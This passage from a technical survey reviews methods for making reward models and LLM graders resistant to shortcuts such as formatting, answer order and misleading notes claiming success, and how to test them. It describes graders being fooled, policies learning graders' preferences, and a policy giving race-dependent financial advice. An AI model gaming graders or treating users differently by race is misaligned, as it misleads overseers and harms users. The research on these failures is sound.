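Another option is to reduce the influence of training pairs that seem to teach a shortcut. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, make small rule-based changes to the preferred answer in each pair, such as removing formatting or padding, and then check how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. The weight of the pair in training is

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

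The sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for each change that reverses the ranking. If an answer leads by 1.5 points with its formatting and 1.1 without it, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If a lead of 0.5 becomes a deficit of 0.3, the weight is at most 0.2.

They tested the method on RM-Bench, which includes hard pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%, so style no longer misled the smaller model on average, but the model still did no better than chance on these pairs. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed.

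The smaller model's overall accuracy was 69.0% with ordinary training, 73.1% when the researchers kept updating the pairs' weights during training, and 66.4% when they fixed the weights beforehand. The early weights did worse because the model hadn't yet learned any shortcuts, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell which pairs teach them. Continual updating requires scoring the altered answers repeatedly. The method also checks only the preferred answer, so it can miss a shortcut that makes the rejected answer look worse. Pairs that the rules can't safely alter keep their full weight.

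### Training a language model to judge consistently

The previous three methods train reward models that output a number, whereas *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model that writes its judgments. The model first learns from examples that contain a rubric, reasoning and a verdict. It then learns to prefer good judgments to biased ones on inputs with changes in answer order, length or format. In the last stage, it earns rewards for verdicts that agree whether it scores answers separately or compares them directly. To show why this is needed, the researchers describe a case where DeepSeek-V3 scored two answers 6 and 8 out of 10 but called them a tie when it compared them.

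The main text describes the final reward as rewarding consistency, but the formula in the appendix compares each verdict with reference scores. A comparison earns 2 points if it matches the order of the reference scores and nothing otherwise, and a separate score loses a point for each point of error. Consistency is therefore a by-product of matching the same reference. This prevents a grader from earning much by consistently calling everything a tie, but it also passes any bias in the reference scores to the grader.

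The two ways of judging agreed on 65.5% of test items, up from 60.6% for the untrained model, so nearly nine tenths of the conflicts remained. On another test, agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, and was 74.5% without the final stage. Yang and colleagues don't report how often swapping the answers reverses a verdict, so their tables don't show how much the training reduced the effect of answer order.

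### Changing how the policy learns

If the grader remains biased, a developer can still adjust the rewards before they reach the policy. The corrections for known error rates described earlier do this for errors that are the same for all answers. For cues in the prompt, Demir and colleagues propose Reward Expectation Matching, which tries to equalise the average rewards of two prompts that should get equivalent answers. It minimises half the squared difference between the averages by adjusting each answer's reward:

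adjusted reward = standardised reward − α × (own average − other average) × (score − own average)

Suppose answers to the prompt about a man average 6 and answers to the one about a woman average 5. With α at 0.1, the value the researchers chose, an answer about the man that scores 8 loses 0.2, and an answer about the woman that scores 7 gains 0.2. But an answer about the man that scores 4 also gains 0.2, so the method closes the gap partly by encouraging worse answers for the group with the higher average.

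This is a particular problem if the gap comes from the reward model. In these experiments, the reward model scored even identical answers higher under the white or male prompt. The method would attribute that gap to the answers and train the policy to write slightly worse ones for white or male users. A transformed version of the method avoids this by swapping the gendered or racial words and then scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Any reward model bias toward one prompt then affects both sets equally.

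The transformed version scored best on equal treatment in open-ended answers, and all the methods earned about as much reward on unrelated prompts as ordinary training. Bias still grew during training with every method, though more slowly. Developers also have to know the cue in advance and build pairs of prompts that differ only in that cue.

The researchers also tried penalising differences in the policy's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, but this worked less well than comparing rewards. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers. The policy gave general advice to a white user who asked how to reach a savings goal, but when a black user asked the same question, it recommended black-led organisations and said that black Americans are underrepresented in retirement savings.

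### Dropping disputed answers

Disagreement between graders can reveal which rewards are doubtful. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with two language models scoring each answer. If the two scores differed by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30%, they replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. This made the disputed answer's advantage under GRPO zero, so it had no effect on the policy.

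Averaging two graders' scores didn't help on its own. On the medical test HealthBench, a policy trained on the average scored 0.307, compared with 0.339 for one trained with the best single grader. Dropping the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347. The best version, which used a different pair of graders and also gave more weight to confident scores, reached 0.364.

These gains are uncertain. The confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling its questions, so they don't show how much the score would vary if the researchers repeated the training. On a science test, where they trained each policy five times, the best version scored 0.412 and the best policy trained with a single grader scored 0.406. GPT-4o-mini was one of the two graders in the best version and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may come from the policy learning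 GPT-4o-mini's preferences. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because no policy trained with a single grader, including GPT-4o-mini, scored above 0.339 on HealthBench.

Disagreement between two graders reveals a cue's influence only if the cue affects them differently. If a false note persuades both, they agree on the wrong verdict and the answer stays in training. Filtering out disagreements also discards a correct verdict whenever only one grader is right, so the policy may learn less from difficult answers.

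### Removing conflicting preferences

Some methods look for contradictions among a grader's verdicts. A grader might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can satisfy. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found such cycles in an average of 4.9% of the sets of answers tested, and in 6.7% for the worst grader. Its method compares every pair of answers in a group and removes the fewest verdicts needed to break all the cycles. Each answer's reward is then its wins minus its losses.

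Breaking a cycle can produce a ranking that the verdicts don't support. In the example, each answer has one win and one loss, so all three start with a reward of 0 and the policy would learn nothing. Removing the verdict for C over A changes the rewards to 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Removing either of the other two verdicts would also break the cycle, but would put B or C first instead. The choice of which verdict to remove is arbitrary here, yet it gives the policy a strong signal. In a larger group, comparisons with other answers may provide a reason to remove one verdict rather than another.

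The researchers report more stable training and better results than with other ways of turning comparisons into rewards. They compared each method's highest score at any point in two training runs, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

Removing cycles does not remove the influence of cues. A grader that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, because lengths have a consistent order. A grader that always picks the first answer produces a cycle if the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A, but a consistent ranking if they appear as A–B, A–C and B–C. Its verdicts are equally worthless in both cases, but removing cycles would leave the second set unchanged.

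### Checking that the grader still responds to what matters

All these methods risk making the grader rigid, so that it ignores relevant changes along with irrelevant ones. Because a rigid grader passes any test of invariance, developers also need a second test set, made of pairs on which the verdict should change. For the database migration, a combined test could look like this:

| Database | No note | Note claims success | Note claims failure |
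|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 records present | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20 records missing | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Comparing verdicts along each row tests whether the grader ignores the notes, and comparing them down each column tests whether it still detects missing records. The second set should also include cases where the note matters. For example, a note might correctly say that record 143 has an entry in a field that should be empty. A grader that had checked only a few other records should then check record 143 and fail the work, but one that had learned to skip notes would pass it. Evaluators should report the two error rates separately, because an improvement in one can hide an increase in the other.

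Demir and colleagues ran a test of this kind on policies. Of their 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,737 called for equivalent answers, 379 called for different ones (such as requests for notable male or female filmmakers), and 466 allowed either approach. They trained on a mixture that included the first two groups, but applied the transformed version of Reward Expectation Matching only to the first.

For open-ended answers, the method did better than ordinary training both on pairs that required equal treatment and on pairs that required different treatment. On a multiple-choice test, it did better on questions that required equal treatment but worse on those that required different treatment. Testing only the equal-treatment questions would have missed the worse result.
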